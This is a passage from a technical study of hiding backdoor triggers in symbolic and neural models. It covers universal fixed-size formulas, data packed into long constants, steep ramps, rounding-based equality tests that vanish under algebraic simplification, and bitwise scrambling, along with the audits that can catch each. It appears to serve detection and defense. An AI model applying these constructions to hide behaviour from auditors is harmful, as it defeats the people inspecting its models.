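A sine function cannot, however, produce every sign pattern on evenly spaced inputs. If g₁ to g₅ are the values of c·sin(ωx) at five evenly spaced points, a standard identity gives g₁ + g₃ = 2t·g₂ and g₃ + g₅ = 2t·g₄, with the same number t in both. If the signs are +, +, +, −, +, then t must be positive by the first equation and negative by the second, so no choice of c and ω produces this pattern.

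Sums of several sine waves obey similar equations. If a sum of N waves is zero at 2N consecutive whole numbers, it is zero at every whole number. So a trigger term that is only a sum of N waves must be nonzero at least once in any 2N consecutive whole numbers, though that value may be too small to notice.

### One formula for every continuous function

Combining periodic functions with other operations removes these limits. *Elementary superexpressive activations* (Yarotsky, 2021) proves that a neural network of fixed size can approximate any continuous function to any accuracy if its units use sine and arcsine. Only the network's constants change from one target to another. A network of fixed size is also a formula of fixed length, so the result applies to symbolic models.

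His simplest construction uses floor and any smooth function that is not a polynomial, such as the exponential. For one input x between 0 and 1, it can take this form:

y = s·exp(floor(M·x))
output = A + D·(y − floor(y))

Written as an expression tree, this formula has 20 nodes and four constants: A, D, M and s. M divides the range of x into narrow cells, and floor(M·x) numbers them 0, 1, 2 and so on. On these cells, y takes the values s, s·e, s·e² and so on. The expression y − floor(y) keeps the part of y after the decimal point, and A and D stretch the result to the range of the target function.

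The remaining task is to find one s that gives the right fractional part in every cell. The powers 1, e, e², … are rationally independent, because e isn't a root of any nonzero polynomial with whole-number coefficients. As s varies, the fractional parts of s, s·e, s·e² and so on therefore come arbitrarily close to every combination. For two cells with targets 0.25 and 0.75, s = 14.25 gives 0.25 and about 0.736.

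Sine and arcsine are continuous, so they can't jump from one cell to the next as floor does. The function arcsin(sin(πx))/π is a zigzag, and adding x to it gives a staircase with sloping ramps between the steps. Yarotsky splits the target into four overlapping parts, each zero on the ramps of its own staircase, and adds the four approximations. For several inputs, he uses Kolmogorov's superposition theorem, by which any continuous function of many variables can be built from addition and continuous functions of one variable.

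*Deep Network Approximation* (Shen, Yang and Zhang, 2021) achieves the same with a triangular wave and the function x/(1 + abs(x)), using 11 layers of 36d(2d + 1) units each for d inputs. With one more layer, the network can output an exact rational value on each of any finite number of separate, closed and bounded regions. It can therefore have a trigger at a single point and a constant output everywhere in the input range that is at least a tiny distance from that point. *Sobolev Approximation by Fixed-Size Neural Networks with Arbitrary Accuracy* (2026) extends the approximation results, showing that a fixed-size network can approximate both a smooth function and its derivative.

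The target function can also be an ordinary rule with one narrow spike added. An auditor of the 20-node formula would then see no equality test, branch or separate trigger term, because the digits of s determine both the rule and the spike.

### How long the constants have to be

The formulas stay short because their constants become long. Yarotsky (2023) gives a simple limit. Suppose a formula has p constants of B bits each and has to match N independently chosen values, each between −V and V, to within ε. Then

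N·log₂(V/ε) ≤ p·B

The four constants of the 20-node formula hold 256 bits in the usual 64-bit format. If V/ε is 256, each value takes eight bits, so the formula can match at most 32 values. Shen and colleagues call the need for extreme precision the "curse of memory". Finding the constants is also hard. Yarotsky notes that searching for s is impractical even for fairly small N, because the computation required grows so quickly with the number of values.

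These papers proved that suitable constants exist but did not give their size. In *On Explicit Super-Expressive Approximation for Neural Networks*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) use the Chinese remainder theorem to give an explicit size. They divide the input range into cells numbered from 1 and round the target in each cell to one of J levels. Cell i gets the divisor 1 + i·c, where c is a multiple of a large factorial, so that no two divisors share a factor. By the theorem, there is a single whole number K that leaves each cell's level as the remainder when divided by that cell's divisor.

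A small case has three cells, four levels and c = 30, which gives the divisors 31, 61 and 91. K = 71983 stores the levels 1, 3 and 2 as its remainders for these divisors. The model computes the cell number with floor, forms the divisor, and takes the remainder of K. For D inputs, the complete network has five layers of at most max(D, 4) units each, whatever the target.

The number K grows quickly as the required accuracy gets finer. Consider a function of one input between 0 and 1, with values between −1 and 1 and slope at most 1. For an accuracy of 0.1, the construction uses 20 cells and 40 levels, and K can have up to about 1,390 bits. For an accuracy of 0.01, the limit is about 252,000 bits. In general, for accuracy ε and D inputs, the number of bits is at most proportional to ε^(−2D)·log(1/ε). Smoother functions need fewer bits. With one input and a slope that changes at a limited rate,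 the exponent of 1/ε falls from 2 to 1.

Constants of these sizes are sufficient, but shorter ones may also work. Listing the levels of the 20 cells directly would take only 106 bits, and listing those of the 200 cells about 1,730. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their construction may contain redundancy. By both the upper and the lower estimates, a short periodic formula that imitates a complicated function must contain at least one very long constant, and an auditor who only counts nodes would miss its length.

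### Keeping sine's argument within bounds

A formula can contain sine without having infinite VC dimension. Yarotsky (2023) considers formulas built from an input x and adjustable constants using addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, ln, exp, sine and arcsine. His first theorem states that the family of functions from any one such formula has a finite VC dimension if the argument of every sine stays inside one fixed, bounded interval for all permitted constants. The formula must also be well defined throughout, with no division by zero and no logarithm of a negative number.

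The proof uses a bound on the number of zeros a function can have. By Rolle's theorem, the derivative of a smooth function has a zero between any two zeros of the function, so the function has at most one more zero than its derivative. For example, the second derivative of p + qx + r·exp(wx), with r and w nonzero, is r·w²·exp(wx), which is never zero. The first derivative therefore has at most one zero and the formula at most two, whatever the constants are. Askold Khovanskii extended this argument to formulas that nest and combine such functions. He reduced the question to counting the common zeros of polynomials, and Bézout's theorem bounds that number in terms of the polynomials' degrees.

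Suppose that no member of a family has more than Z zeros, except the function that is zero everywhere. To label 2Z + 2 inputs alternately positive and not positive, a member would need at least Z + 1 zeros. No member can produce this labeling, so the family's VC dimension is at most 2Z + 1.

This argument applies to sine only on a bounded interval. Between −100 and 100, sin(x) has 63 zeros, but sin(ωx) can have arbitrarily many if ω can grow without limit. The argument still holds with maximum, step functions and similar branching operations, because each divides the input range into finitely many pieces. Yarotsky's 2021 paper uses the same method to show that most standard neural network units, including ReLU and the sigmoid, can't approximate every continuous function at a fixed size.

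The theorem also requires every intermediate result to be a real number. Since sin(x) equals (exp(ix) − exp(−ix))/(2i), bounding sine has no effect if the language permits complex exponentials. Even if the grammar has no constant i, the software might introduce complex numbers, for instance by returning a complex result for the logarithm of a negative number.

A finite VC dimension does not rule out hidden triggers, as the family of equality tests showed. The expression exp(−20·(a − c)·(a − c)) contains no sine, yet it equals 1 when a = c and is below 3 × 10^-9 at every other whole number. Bounding the sine's argument limits how often a formula of a given form can switch between behaviours, but a trigger needs only one switch.

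### Three levels of expressiveness

Yarotsky's 2023 paper separates three properties that a family of formulas with adjustable constants can have. The weakest is an infinite VC dimension. The second is finite fitting, the ability to come arbitrarily close to any outputs on every finite set of inputs. The strongest is universality, the ability to approximate every continuous function on the whole interval from 0 to 1. Every universal family has finite fitting, and every family with finite fitting has an infinite VC dimension.

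| Family, with the size of the formula fixed | Infinite VC dimension | Finite fitting | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary functions with sine's argument bounded | no | no | no |
| c·sin(ωx), or a sum of N sine waves | yes | no | no |
| c·sin(ω·σ(bx) + h), with σ a non-polynomial function such as exp | yes | yes | no |
| c·sin(sum of N sine waves) + h | yes | yes | no |
| Suitable combinations of sine and arcsine | yes | yes | yes |
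| Suitable combinations of floor and a smooth non-polynomial function | yes | yes | yes |

The expression inside the sine matters most. If it is a polynomial in x, the outputs at enough evenly spaced inputs must satisfy a fixed polynomial equation, as the outputs of a single wave do. This remains true if the formula combines several such sines and exponentials using arithmetic and roots. Yarotsky extends the result to networks in which every path from input to output passes through at most one sine, exponential or sigmoid unit, even if other units branch. The equation is the same for every choice of constants, so there are sets of outputs that no choice can produce.

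A non-polynomial expression inside the sine removes the restriction. The formula c·sin(ω·exp(b·x) + h) has 11 nodes and can fit any finite data set to any accuracy. Yarotsky calls models that can fit any finite data set but are not universal approximators especially dangerous for generalization, because a perfect fit on the training data gives almost no information about values between the training points.

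Such a model differs from one with a hidden trigger because it usually oscillates wildly between the data points. It is therefore wrong on a large share of new inputs, and a few random tests will expose it. A universal family should concern an auditor more, since it can follow the ordinary rule closely over nearly the whole range and depart from it in one narrow place. All the known universal formulas that Yarotsky discusses include something that can produce nearly flat steps, such as floor, arcsine or integration. He conjectures that fixed-size networks that use only sine can't be universal, but this hasn't been proved in general.

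### Richardson's theorem

An auditor could subtract the ordinary rule from the model and use algebra, rather than tests, to check whether the difference is zero everywhere. An algorithm can always do this check if the formulas contain only real variables, addition, multiplication and comparisons. *Deciding Predicate Logical Theories of Real-Valued Functions* (2023) notes that adding sine makes the theory undecidable, because a periodic function can encode the whole numbers.

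Daniel Richardson proved the central result in *Some undecidable problems involving elementary functions of a real variable* (1968). He considered expressions in one real variable x built from the constants 1, log 2 and π and the functions x, sin x and e^x, using addition, subtraction, multiplication and composition. No algorithm can decide for every such expression whether it is positive anywhere, or whether it has a real root, as Laczkovich explains in *Schanuel's conjecture and the roots of elementary functions* (2025).

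We have to add absolute value to extend the theorem to the question of whether an expression is zero everywhere. Weisstein's *Richardson's Theorem* gives the full list of primitives for this version: the rational numbers, π, ln 2, the variable x, addition, multiplication, composition, and the sine, exponential and absolute value functions. Absolute value is needed because abs(f) − f is zero everywhere exactly when f is never negative, so an algorithm that could recognise expressions that are zero everywhere could also decide whether f is ever negative. *Symbolic Mathematical Computation 1965--1975* (2025) reports that Richardson's inclusion of absolute value was somewhat controversial at the time. In a symbolic model, absolute value is an ordinary primitive, and a grammar without it can usually rebuild it from a maximum or a square root.

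#### How sine brings back whole-number equations

The proof turns the whole-number equations of the previous section into questions about real functions. For a polynomial P with whole-number coefficients, consider

P(x₁, …, x_n)² + sin²(πx₁) + … + sin²(πx_n)

Every term is at least zero, so the sum is zero only if every x is a whole number and P is zero there. An algorithm that could decide whether such a function has a real zero could also decide whether P = 0 has a solution in whole numbers, which no algorithm can do in general.

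Deciding the sign takes more care, because P might be very small near a whole-number point without being zero at it. The survey *Undecidable problems* (2012) gives a function that deals with this:

−2 + 4P² + G·(sin²(πx₁) + … + sin²(πx_n))

Here G is a polynomial large enough to make the sine terms outweigh the rest except very close to whole-number points. The function equals −2 at any whole-number point where P is zero, and is never negative if there is no such point. To reduce the problem to one variable, the proof replaces the unknowns with oscillating functions of a single x that together come arbitrarily close to every combination of values.

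In 1968 mathematicians had proved undecidability only for equations with exponentials, so Richardson needed e^x and log 2 to express powers of 2. Matiyasevich's theorem of 1970 made both unnecessary. Laczkovich (2003), in *The removal of π from some undecidable problems involving elementary functions*, also removed π. Even for functions built by adding and multiplying integers, x, sin(x^n) and sin(x·sin(x^n)), it is undecidable whether a function takes a positive value or whether it has a root.

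#### What an auditor can still decide

The result concerns whole families of expressions. Poonen points out in *Undecidable problems* (2012) that a single yes-or-no question can't be undecidable in this sense, because some algorithm answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which one. An auditor may therefore succeed with a particular model.

The nested sine sin(x·sin(x^n)) matters, much as non-polynomial expressions inside a sine did in Yarotsky's classification. If the grammar permits only sums and products of whole numbers, sin(x^n) and cos(x^n), an algorithm can decide whether an expression is ever positive. Laczkovich shows that an algorithm can also decide whether it has a root if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement about exponentials of complex numbers, is true. Under the same assumption, an algorithm can still decide whether a root exists between two given rational numbers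 when the grammar also includes x itself.

Even these simpler expressions can depend on number theory. Laczkovich's example is 2 + cos(x) + cos(x²), which is zero only if both cosines equal −1. Then x and x² would both be odd multiples of π, so π would equal one odd whole number divided by the square of another. Since π is irrational, the trigger [2 + cos(x) + cos(x·x) = 0] never fires in exact arithmetic. But the expression is about 0.097 at x = π and 0.025 at x = 13π, and it comes arbitrarily close to zero for larger x, so the condition could still evaluate as true on a computer that rounds its results.

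## Large and high-precision constants

The universal formulas of the previous section have few symbols because their constants have very many digits. A constant can help a trigger in three ways. It can store data for other operations to read out. It can make a slope steep enough to work like an equality test. In ordinary computer arithmetic, it can force the machine to round, and rounding supplies operations that the grammar doesn't list.

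### A picture stored in a number

The best-known example of stored data comes from a paper about drawing graphs correctly. Tupper (2001), in *Reliable Two-Dimensional Graphing Methods for Mathematical Formulae with Two Free Variables*, included this inequality among the test cases:

1/2 < floor((floor(y/17)·2^(−17·floor(x) − (floor(y) mod 17))) mod 2)

Graphing software colours a point black if the inequality holds there. Tupper plotted the inequality for x from 0 to 106 and y from k to k + 17, where k is a particular 543-digit number. This region contains 106 × 17 = 1,802 unit squares, and the black ones form a picture of the inequality itself.

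All the information about the picture is in k. It equals 17·N, where N is a whole number whose binary digits, padded with zeros to 1,802 places, give the colours of the squares. For the square in column x and row r, where y is k + r, the formula works in four steps:

1. floor(y/17) removes the row number and leaves N.
2. floor(y) mod 17 recovers r, and 17x + r is then the number of the square.
3. Multiplying N by 2^−(17x + r) shifts its binary digits until the digit for this square is just to the left of the point.
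4. The remainder modulo 2 removes everything further left, and floor removes everything to the right, which leaves 0 or 1.

A version with 3 in place of 17 is small enough to check by hand. Let N = 186, which is 10111010 in binary, so that k = 558. Column 1, row 2 is square number 5. Dividing 186 by 2^5 gives 5.8125, the remainder modulo 2 is 1.8125, and the floor is 1, so the square is black. Column 2, row 0 is square number 6. Dividing 186 by 2^6 gives 2.90625, the remainder modulo 2 is 0.90625, and the floor is 0, so the square is white. The nine squares form a plus sign.

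The inequality contains no constant above 17, because k only says where to look. At other heights it draws every other picture that is 17 squares high, so it had to draw itself somewhere. To use the same method in a symbolic model, the writer would put N into the formula:

3a + 5b + 1000·(floor(N/2^a) mod 2)

This model adds 1000 whenever digit number a of N is 1, counting from zero at the right. If N has 1,802 digits, the writer can put triggers on any of the 2^1802 subsets of the values of a from 0 to 1801. When a is above 1801, the extra term is always zero. The model has 18 nodes whichever subset the writer chooses.

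This method is wasteful for a single trigger. Placing one at a = 2718281828 would take an N with over 2.7 billion binary digits, about 340 megabytes, whereas an equality test needs a 32-bit constant. A stored table is worth using despite its length when the writer wants many triggers in a small range and they follow no pattern.

### One constant for a whole data set

A constant can also hold a list of measurements. Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, fits any list of numbers between 0 and 1 with a formula that has one adjustable constant, α:

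sin²(2^(xτ)·arcsin(√α))

Here x is the position in the list (0, 1, 2 and so on) and τ is the number of binary digits kept for each value. With different values of α, Boué's formula produces outlines of animals, a recording of a voice saying "Hello world", and small colour pictures of cats, trucks and ships. Steven Piantadosi had published a formula of this kind in 2018.

The method is easier to follow without the sine. The writer first converts each value to τ binary digits and joins the results into one long binary fraction. With τ = 2, the values 0.75, 0.25 and 0.5 become 11, 01 and 10. Joined, they make 0.110110, which is 0.84375 in decimal.

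Doubling a binary fraction moves every digit one place to the left, and dropping the whole part then removes the digit that has crossed the point. Doubling 0.84375 twice gives 3.375, and dropping the 3 leaves 0.375. In binary this is 0.0110, which begins with the digits 01 of the second value, so it differs from 0.25 by less than 1/4. Two more doublings give 1.5, and dropping the 1 leaves 0.5, the third value. In general, value number x is approximately 2^(xτ)·α mod 1, with an error below 2^-τ.

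Repeated doubling of this kind is a standard example in chaos theory because each step increases the effect of digits that were previously too small to matter.

Sine makes the remainder operation unnecessary because sin² repeats every π, so sin²(πz) depends only on the fractional part of z. For each value v, the writer stores arcsin(√v)/π instead of v. The writer then joins the stored numbers into one fraction z and sets α = sin²(πz), and the formula turns each stored number back into its original value. The formula has 12 nodes and is smooth everywhere. A language that omits floor, remainder and comparisons but keeps sine, arcsine and powers can therefore still read stored data.

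Boué calculates that 1,000 values at eight bits each need about 8,000 bits, or 2,400 decimal digits. No standard number format holds that many, so the program needs an arbitrary-precision arithmetic library. The formula also learns nothing from the data, since it stores the values uncompressed and its outputs beyond the end of the list are unrelated to them. Boué takes this as evidence against judging a model by its parameter count, and recommends measures based on description length.

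A writer can change one stored value without visibly changing α. In the version without sine, value number 700 occupies binary digits 5,601 to 5,608. Altering only those digits leaves α the same to about 1,685 decimal places. Later values are unchanged, value 699 changes by less than 1/256, and earlier ones change far less. Software that prints constants to 15 or 20 digits would print the two models identically.

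### How much one constant can hold

Yarotsky's limit, N·log₂(V/ε) ≤ p·B, means that a single 64-bit constant can hold at most eight values accurate to one part in 256, 64 yes-or-no choices, or the locations of two randomly chosen 32-bit triggers. A formula that reads only the significant digits of a 64-bit floating-point number has 53 bits available, enough for six eight-bit values.

| Data | Bits | 64-bit constants needed |
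|---|---|---|
| One randomly chosen 32-bit trigger | 32 | 1 |
| A black-and-white picture, 8 by 8 | 64 | 1 |
| Tupper's picture, 106 by 17 | 1,802 | 29 |
| 1,000 values at eight bits each | 8,000 | 125 |
| A colour picture, 32 by 32, at eight bits per colour | 24,576 | 384 |
| A yes or no for every 32-bit number | 4,294,967,296 | 67,108,864 |

Yarotsky concludes that with ordinary floating-point constants, universal formulas can usually produce only crude approximations. A short formula that uses standard number formats therefore can't hide a large table, although one 64-bit constant is more than enough for one trigger. An auditor has reason to look closely at the constants in a short model that runs only with an arbitrary-precision library.

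A constant's digits can store separate outputs for different inputs only if the grammar can separate those digits. In the formula N·a, every digit of N affects the output at every nonzero a, so the writer can't reserve one digit for one input. Tupper's formula and Boué's both shift the number by an amount that depends on the input, then discard the unwanted digits with floor, remainder or sine. An equality test instead compares all the constant's digits with the input's at once. If a one-input model uses only addition and multiplication in exact arithmetic, it differs from its ordinary rule by a polynomial. Unless that polynomial is zero everywhere, it is zero at only a few inputs, however long its constants are, so the model departs from the rule almost everywhere.

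### Steep ramps

On real inputs, the equality test built from a maximum also responds to values near c. A large constant K narrows the response:

max(0, 1 − K·abs(a − c))

The result is 1 at c and falls linearly to zero at a distance of 1/K on either side. It exceeds 1/2 only on an interval of width 1/K. If a is uniformly random between 0 and 1 and K is 10^12, the chance that the term has any effect is one in 500 billion. The formula has ten nodes whatever the value of K.

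In machine arithmetic this approximation can become exact. If c is a 32-bit floating-point number between 1/2 and 1 and K is 2^24, the term is already zero at both neighbours of c, so no other number in that format can trigger it.

Arithmetic and a square root are enough to build the ramp, so the grammar doesn't need an operator for maximum or absolute value. Tupper points out that max(f, g) equals (f + g + abs(f − g))/2 and that abs(f) equals √(f·f).

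A steep ramp takes few symbols to write, since the constant 10^12 is short and a larger one is hardly any longer. The location c takes more, because putting a response of width 10^-12 at a randomly drawn place requires specifying c to about 40 binary digits, by the counting argument. If the grammar limits c to three decimal digits, the writer has about a thousand places to choose from. The trigger can still be extremely rare at any of them, but people type numbers such as 0.25 more often than a uniform distribution would predict.

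A limit on the size of constants doesn't by itself limit steepness, because a formula can build large numbers from small ones. Squaring 100 three times gives 10^16. It can also nest ramps. If clip(z) keeps z between 0 and 1, then clip(1000·clip(1000·z)) rises with slope 1,000,000. To guarantee a minimum width for every response, a designer would have to limit the slope of the whole formula.

### Rounding as a source of operations

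Most computers follow the IEEE 754 standard for floating-point arithmetic. *Floating-point arithmetic* (Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues, 2023) gives its main rule, which is that each operation must return the infinitely precise result rounded to the target format. The 64-bit format has 53 significant binary digits, so between 2^53 and 2^54 it can represent only even whole numbers.

The number 2^53 + 1 is therefore halfway between two representable numbers. In the usual rounding mode, which *Numerical Features of Low-Precision Mathematical Hardware* lists as round-to-nearest with "ties even", a tie goes to the number whose last binary digit is 0, in this case 2^53. Evaluated from left to right, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. The result also depends on the number format. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example 2^24 + 1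 − 2^24, which is 0 in the 32-bit format and 1 in the 64-bit format.

#### A remainder from three operations

Between 2^52 and 2^53, the 64-bit format contains exactly the whole numbers. If x is positive and no larger than 2^52, adding 2^52 therefore rounds x to a whole number, and subtracting 2^52 again leaves the rounded value. For example, 2.7 becomes 3. The method fails for small negative numbers, because just below 2^52 the format also contains halves, and −0.4 becomes −0.5. Replacing 2^52 with C = 6755399441055744, which is 1.5 times as large, leaves room on both sides. Let

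R(x) = (x + C) − C

R(x) is then the whole number nearest to x, as long as x is between −2^51 and 2^51. A remainder follows with no further operations:

a mod 7 = a − 7·R(a/7 − 3/7)

The model can compute a/7 by multiplying a by a stored constant. Suppose a = 7q + r, with r between 0 and 6. Then a/7 − 3/7 equals q + (r − 3)/7, which is within 3/7 of q, so R returns q, and a − 7q is the remainder. For a = 20, the expression inside R is about 2.43, R returns 2, and the result is 6. For a = 21, it is about 2.57, R returns 3, and the result is 0. For any other divisor m, the writer subtracts (m − 1)/(2m) instead of 3/7. The small errors in a/m don't matter for 32-bit inputs, because the expression is always at least 1/(2m) from the point where rounding changes direction.

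In exact algebra, C cancels, so anyone simplifying the expression by hand would replace it with 3. The machine instead returns 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 in turn.

If a formula can multiply inputs together, rounding also lets it test equality. Let t = 2^54·(a − c)·(a − c), and consider (1 + t) − t. If a = c, then t is 0 and the result is 1. For any other whole number a, t is at least 2^54. Floating-point numbers of that size are at least 4 apart, so adding 1 has no effect and the result is 0. In exact arithmetic, the result is 1 for every a. A grammar with only addition, subtraction and multiplication can therefore express equality tests if the software evaluates its formulas in floating point.

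The way a programmer compiles the model can determine whether such a trigger exists. Some compiler settings rearrange floating-point operations as if the arithmetic were exact, which can remove the rounding that the trigger relies on. The same formula could therefore produce different models under different compiler settings.

#### Linear networks that are not linear

A layer of a neural network usually multiplies its inputs by constants, adds the results, and applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU. Without the nonlinear function, any number of layers is algebraically equivalent to one layer, which can only compute weighted sums. Two experiments used rounding in place of the nonlinear function.

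OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) used numbers close to zero. The smallest normal positive number in the 32-bit format is 2^-126. TensorFlow, the software used in the experiment, replaced smaller results with zero in most operations. If two numbers are 0.4 and 0.5 times that minimum, adding them and then dividing by the minimum gives 0, but dividing first and then adding gives 0.9. The researchers scaled the signals in a network with three layers of weights down to this range and trained it to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST collection.

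The usual training method, backpropagation, calculates slopes from the algebraic formula and so ignores rounding. Trained this way, the linear network reached 92% accuracy on new images. The researchers then used evolution strategies, which estimate slopes by running the network with slightly altered constants and comparing the results. These estimates include the effects of rounding, and accuracy on new images rose to 96.7%. Nobody designed the nonlinear behaviour by hand, so a search that scores models by running them can produce behaviour that depends on rounding.

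*GradIEEEnt half decent* (Tom 7, 2023) obtained the effect at ordinary magnitudes. Tom 7 is the pen name of Tom Murphy, whose paper appeared in the Association for Computational Heresy's *A Record of the Proceedings of SIGBOVIK 2023*. SIGBOVIK is a comic conference, but the experiments are real. Murphy used the 16-bit floating-point format, which keeps 11 significant binary digits, and allowed only addition and multiplication by constants. In this format, x + 128 − 128 is a staircase, with steps of 1/8 for positive x and 1/16 for negative x. Multiplying x by 1 − 1/2048 five hundred times, then scaling the result back up, gives a zigzag line.

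A network with the zigzag between its layers recognised 97.3% of the MNIST test digits, compared with 82.0% for the same network without it. When Murphy replaced the zigzag network with the algebraically equivalent single layer, accuracy fell to 39.2%. An auditor who simplified the network before studying it would therefore have studied a different and much less accurate model.

Murphy then built triggers, although the paper doesn't use that word. He divided the range from −1 to 1 into 256 equal intervals, one for each byte value, and used a computer search to find formulas that are nonzero on one interval and zero on all the others. The example he prints simplifies algebraically to a constant. He could produce any function from bytes to bytes by multiplying 256 such formulas by chosen numbers and adding the results. A second, much shorter method follows the same plan as the remainder by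 7 above. To add two bytes modulo 256, it multiplies their sum by 1/256, subtracts about 0.4976, then adds 1712 and subtracts it again. The result is 1 if the sum is 256 or more and 0 otherwise. The formula then subtracts 256 times that result from the sum.

Rounding also affects formal proofs about neural networks. Szász and colleagues showed that a verifier can correctly analyse a network's exact mathematical form and still miss behaviour that depends on rounding in the deployed version.

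### Limits on constants and on arithmetic

Limiting the number of digits in each constant makes stored data visible in the formula's node count, which rises with the amount of data. If each constant can have at most nine digits, Boué's 2,400 digits need about 270 constants, plus operations to join them together. Writing long numbers as powers doesn't avoid this. For example, 9^(9^9) has hundreds of millions of digits, but the writer can't choose them individually.

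Penalizing description length has a similar effect without a fixed limit. Software that counts each constant as one unit treats Boué's α like the number 3, while a measure that counts digits assigns it 8,000 bits. But this penalty hardly affects steep ramps or rounding, because their constants have short descriptions. The rounding constant C can be written as 3·2^51, which takes about 21 bits by Desmond's measure with six kinds of symbol. A designer has to limit slopes to exclude steep ramps, and change the arithmetic to exclude triggers based on rounding.

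Exact arithmetic with whole numbers or fractions removes rounding, so the remainder expression above always equals 3, as it does in algebra. But numbers can become very long. For example, ten squarings in a row multiply the number of digits by about a thousand. Exact arithmetic also makes it practical to read data out of long constants, so it works best with a penalty on the number of digits. It can't handle functions such as sine and the exponential, whose values usually have no finite exact form.

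Fixed-point arithmetic is a compromise that stores every number as a multiple of one fixed step, such as 1/100. Addition is exact unless the result is too large, so the order of additions no longer matters. Szász and colleagues mention it as a promising route for verification because its rounding error has a known bound. But multiplication still rounds. With a step of 1/100, half of 0.08 is 0.04, and doubling that gives 0.08 again. Half of 0.07 is 0.035, which has to be rounded to 0.03 or 0.04, so doubling gives 0.06 or 0.08. The result differs from the original number only when the original is an odd number of steps, so a formula can use the difference to compute a remainder modulo 2. The software also has to stop with an error when a result is too large, because wraparound would also give a remainder.

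If the model has to run in floating point, an auditor can at least detect where rounding matters. Interval arithmetic, which Tupper's graphing method uses, replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound and rounds the bounds outward. Take the equality test (1 + t) − t at t = 2^54. The bounds for 1 + t are 2^54 and 2^54 + 4, and subtracting t leaves an interval from 0 to 4. The ordinary calculation gives 0 and the exact answer is 1, but an auditor can tell from the interval's width that the computed result has no reliable digits.

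An auditor can also run the model in both exact and floating-point arithmetic. The auditor should compare intermediate results as well as final outputs, because later operations can cancel a difference. The expression (1 + t) − t is 1 in exact arithmetic and 0 in floating point for almost every input, so a single random test is enough to expose that step without guessing the trigger.

### Constants with a public derivation

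None of these measures rules out a constant of ordinary length chosen for a hidden purpose. Cryptographers have dealt with this problem for decades, because many of their algorithms contain constants that look random.

SHA-1 is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a 160-bit number. It should be impractical to find a collision, meaning two different files with the same hash. The calculation has 80 steps and uses four 32-bit constants, one for each group of 20 steps. In 2014 Ange Albertini, Jean-Philippe Aumasson and colleagues designed a version that changed only those four constants. They chose the new values together with a collision, which gave them pairs of usable files with different contents and the same hash. The altered constants look no more suspicious than the originals. The study didn't break standard SHA-1, but it showed that 128 bits of unexplained constants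 can give a designer an advantage over every other user.

The standard constants have a simple derivation that anyone can check. The first, 1518500249, is the whole part of 2^30·√2, and the other three are derived in the same way from the square roots of 3, 5 and 10. Cryptographers call such constants "nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers".

A public derivation reduces the designer's freedom but does not eliminate it. The designer could try square roots, cube roots and logarithms of many small numbers, truncate the digits in different ways, and publish only the derivation whose result suits them. If there are a million plausible derivations, the designer has about 20 bits of choice. That is enough to find a constant with a property that only one random number in a million has, but far too little to aim a trigger at a randomly drawn 32-bit input.

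Most constants in a symbolic model come from fitting data, so the corresponding derivation is the data, the fitting program and its random seed. An auditor who has all three can repeat the fit and compare the digits. Any digits that the data don't determine serve no purpose in the ordinary rule, so the auditor can round them off and test whether the model still performs as well. Rounding to 15 digits would destroy nearly all the data in Boué's α. Rounding is less effective against an equality test. For example, rounding 2718281828 to two digits gives 2700000000, so a different input sets off the trigger instead of the writer's original one.

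## Bitwise operations and hash-like compositions

A patient reader can work out the location of most of the chosen triggers so far from their formulas, whether the writer put it in a constant, a list of remainders or a run of digits. The exception was the trigger that required factoring a large number. Bitwise operations, which act on the binary digits of a number, give a writer a more general way to hide the location. They can scramble an input so thoroughly that a reader can see the whole trigger condition in the formula and still not know which input meets it.

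### Four operations on four digits

Let x be 1011 in binary, which is 11, and let y be 0110, which is 6.

| Operation | Result | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| x ⊕ y (exclusive-or) | 1101 = 13 | 1 where the digits differ |
| x & y (and) | 0010 = 2 | 1 where both digits are 1 |
| x shifted left by 1 | 0110 = 6 | the first digit drops off and a 0 enters on the right |
| x shifted right by 1 | 0101 = 5 | the last digit drops off and a 0 enters on the left |
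| x rotated left by 1 | 0111 = 7 | the first digit moves to the right-hand end |

Exclusive-or (⊕) is binary addition without carries, so two 1s in the same place give 0 and nothing passes to the next place. Bitwise AND (&) marks the places where both digits are 1, and doubling the result moves each missing carry one place to the left. Adding these carries back gives the ordinary sum, x + y = (x ⊕ y) + 2·(x & y). For x = 10 and y = 7, that is 13 + 4 = 17.

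### Exclusive-or and rotation alone

A formula can contain thousands of exclusive-ors and rotations and still be easy to undo. Consider this trigger on a four-digit input, where rotl(x, r) means x rotated left by r places:

[x ⊕ rotl(x, 1) ⊕ rotl(x, 2) = 0110]

Call the digits of x, from left to right, x₃, x₂, x₁ and x₀. The condition is then four equations:

- x₃ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ x₁ = 0
- x₂ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₀ = 1
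- x₁ ⊕ x₀ ⊕ x₃ = 1
- x₀ ⊕ x₃ ⊕ x₂ = 0

Each unknown appears in three of the four equations, so combining all four with exclusive-or gives x₃ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₀ = 0. Comparing this with the first equation gives x₀ = 0, and comparing it with the others gives x₃ = 1, x₂ = 1 and x₁ = 0, so the trigger is 1100.

These equations are linear, meaning they never multiply one unknown by another. Schoolbook elimination, which removes one unknown at a time, solves any such system. A 32-bit input gives only 32 equations, however long the formula is, and elimination takes at most about 33,000 single-bit steps. The auditor can write the equations down without reading the formula, by evaluating it at zero and at the 32 inputs that have a single 1 bit.

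The carries in ordinary addition break this method. If adding 1 were linear apart from a constant, the exclusive-or of its results for 0, 1 and 2 would equal its result for 3, because 0 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 2 = 3. The results for 0, 1 and 2 are 0001, 0010 and 0011, whose exclusive-or is 0000, but 3 + 1 is 0100. A carry happens when two digits are both 1, so it is a product of unknowns, and the next carry multiplies that product by further unknowns. In a sum of two 32-bit numbers, the last digit is linear in the digits of the inputs, but the first digit is a polynomial of degree 32 in them.

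Without rotation, addition and exclusive-or still let an auditor find a trigger one digit at a time, starting from the right. Carries move only to the left, so the last digit of the result depends only on the last digits of the inputs, the last two digits only on the last two, and so on. At each step, the auditor can discard partial answers that don't fit. Rotation prevents this by moving the digits with the most complicated carries back to the right-hand end, where the next addition spreads their effects to the left again.

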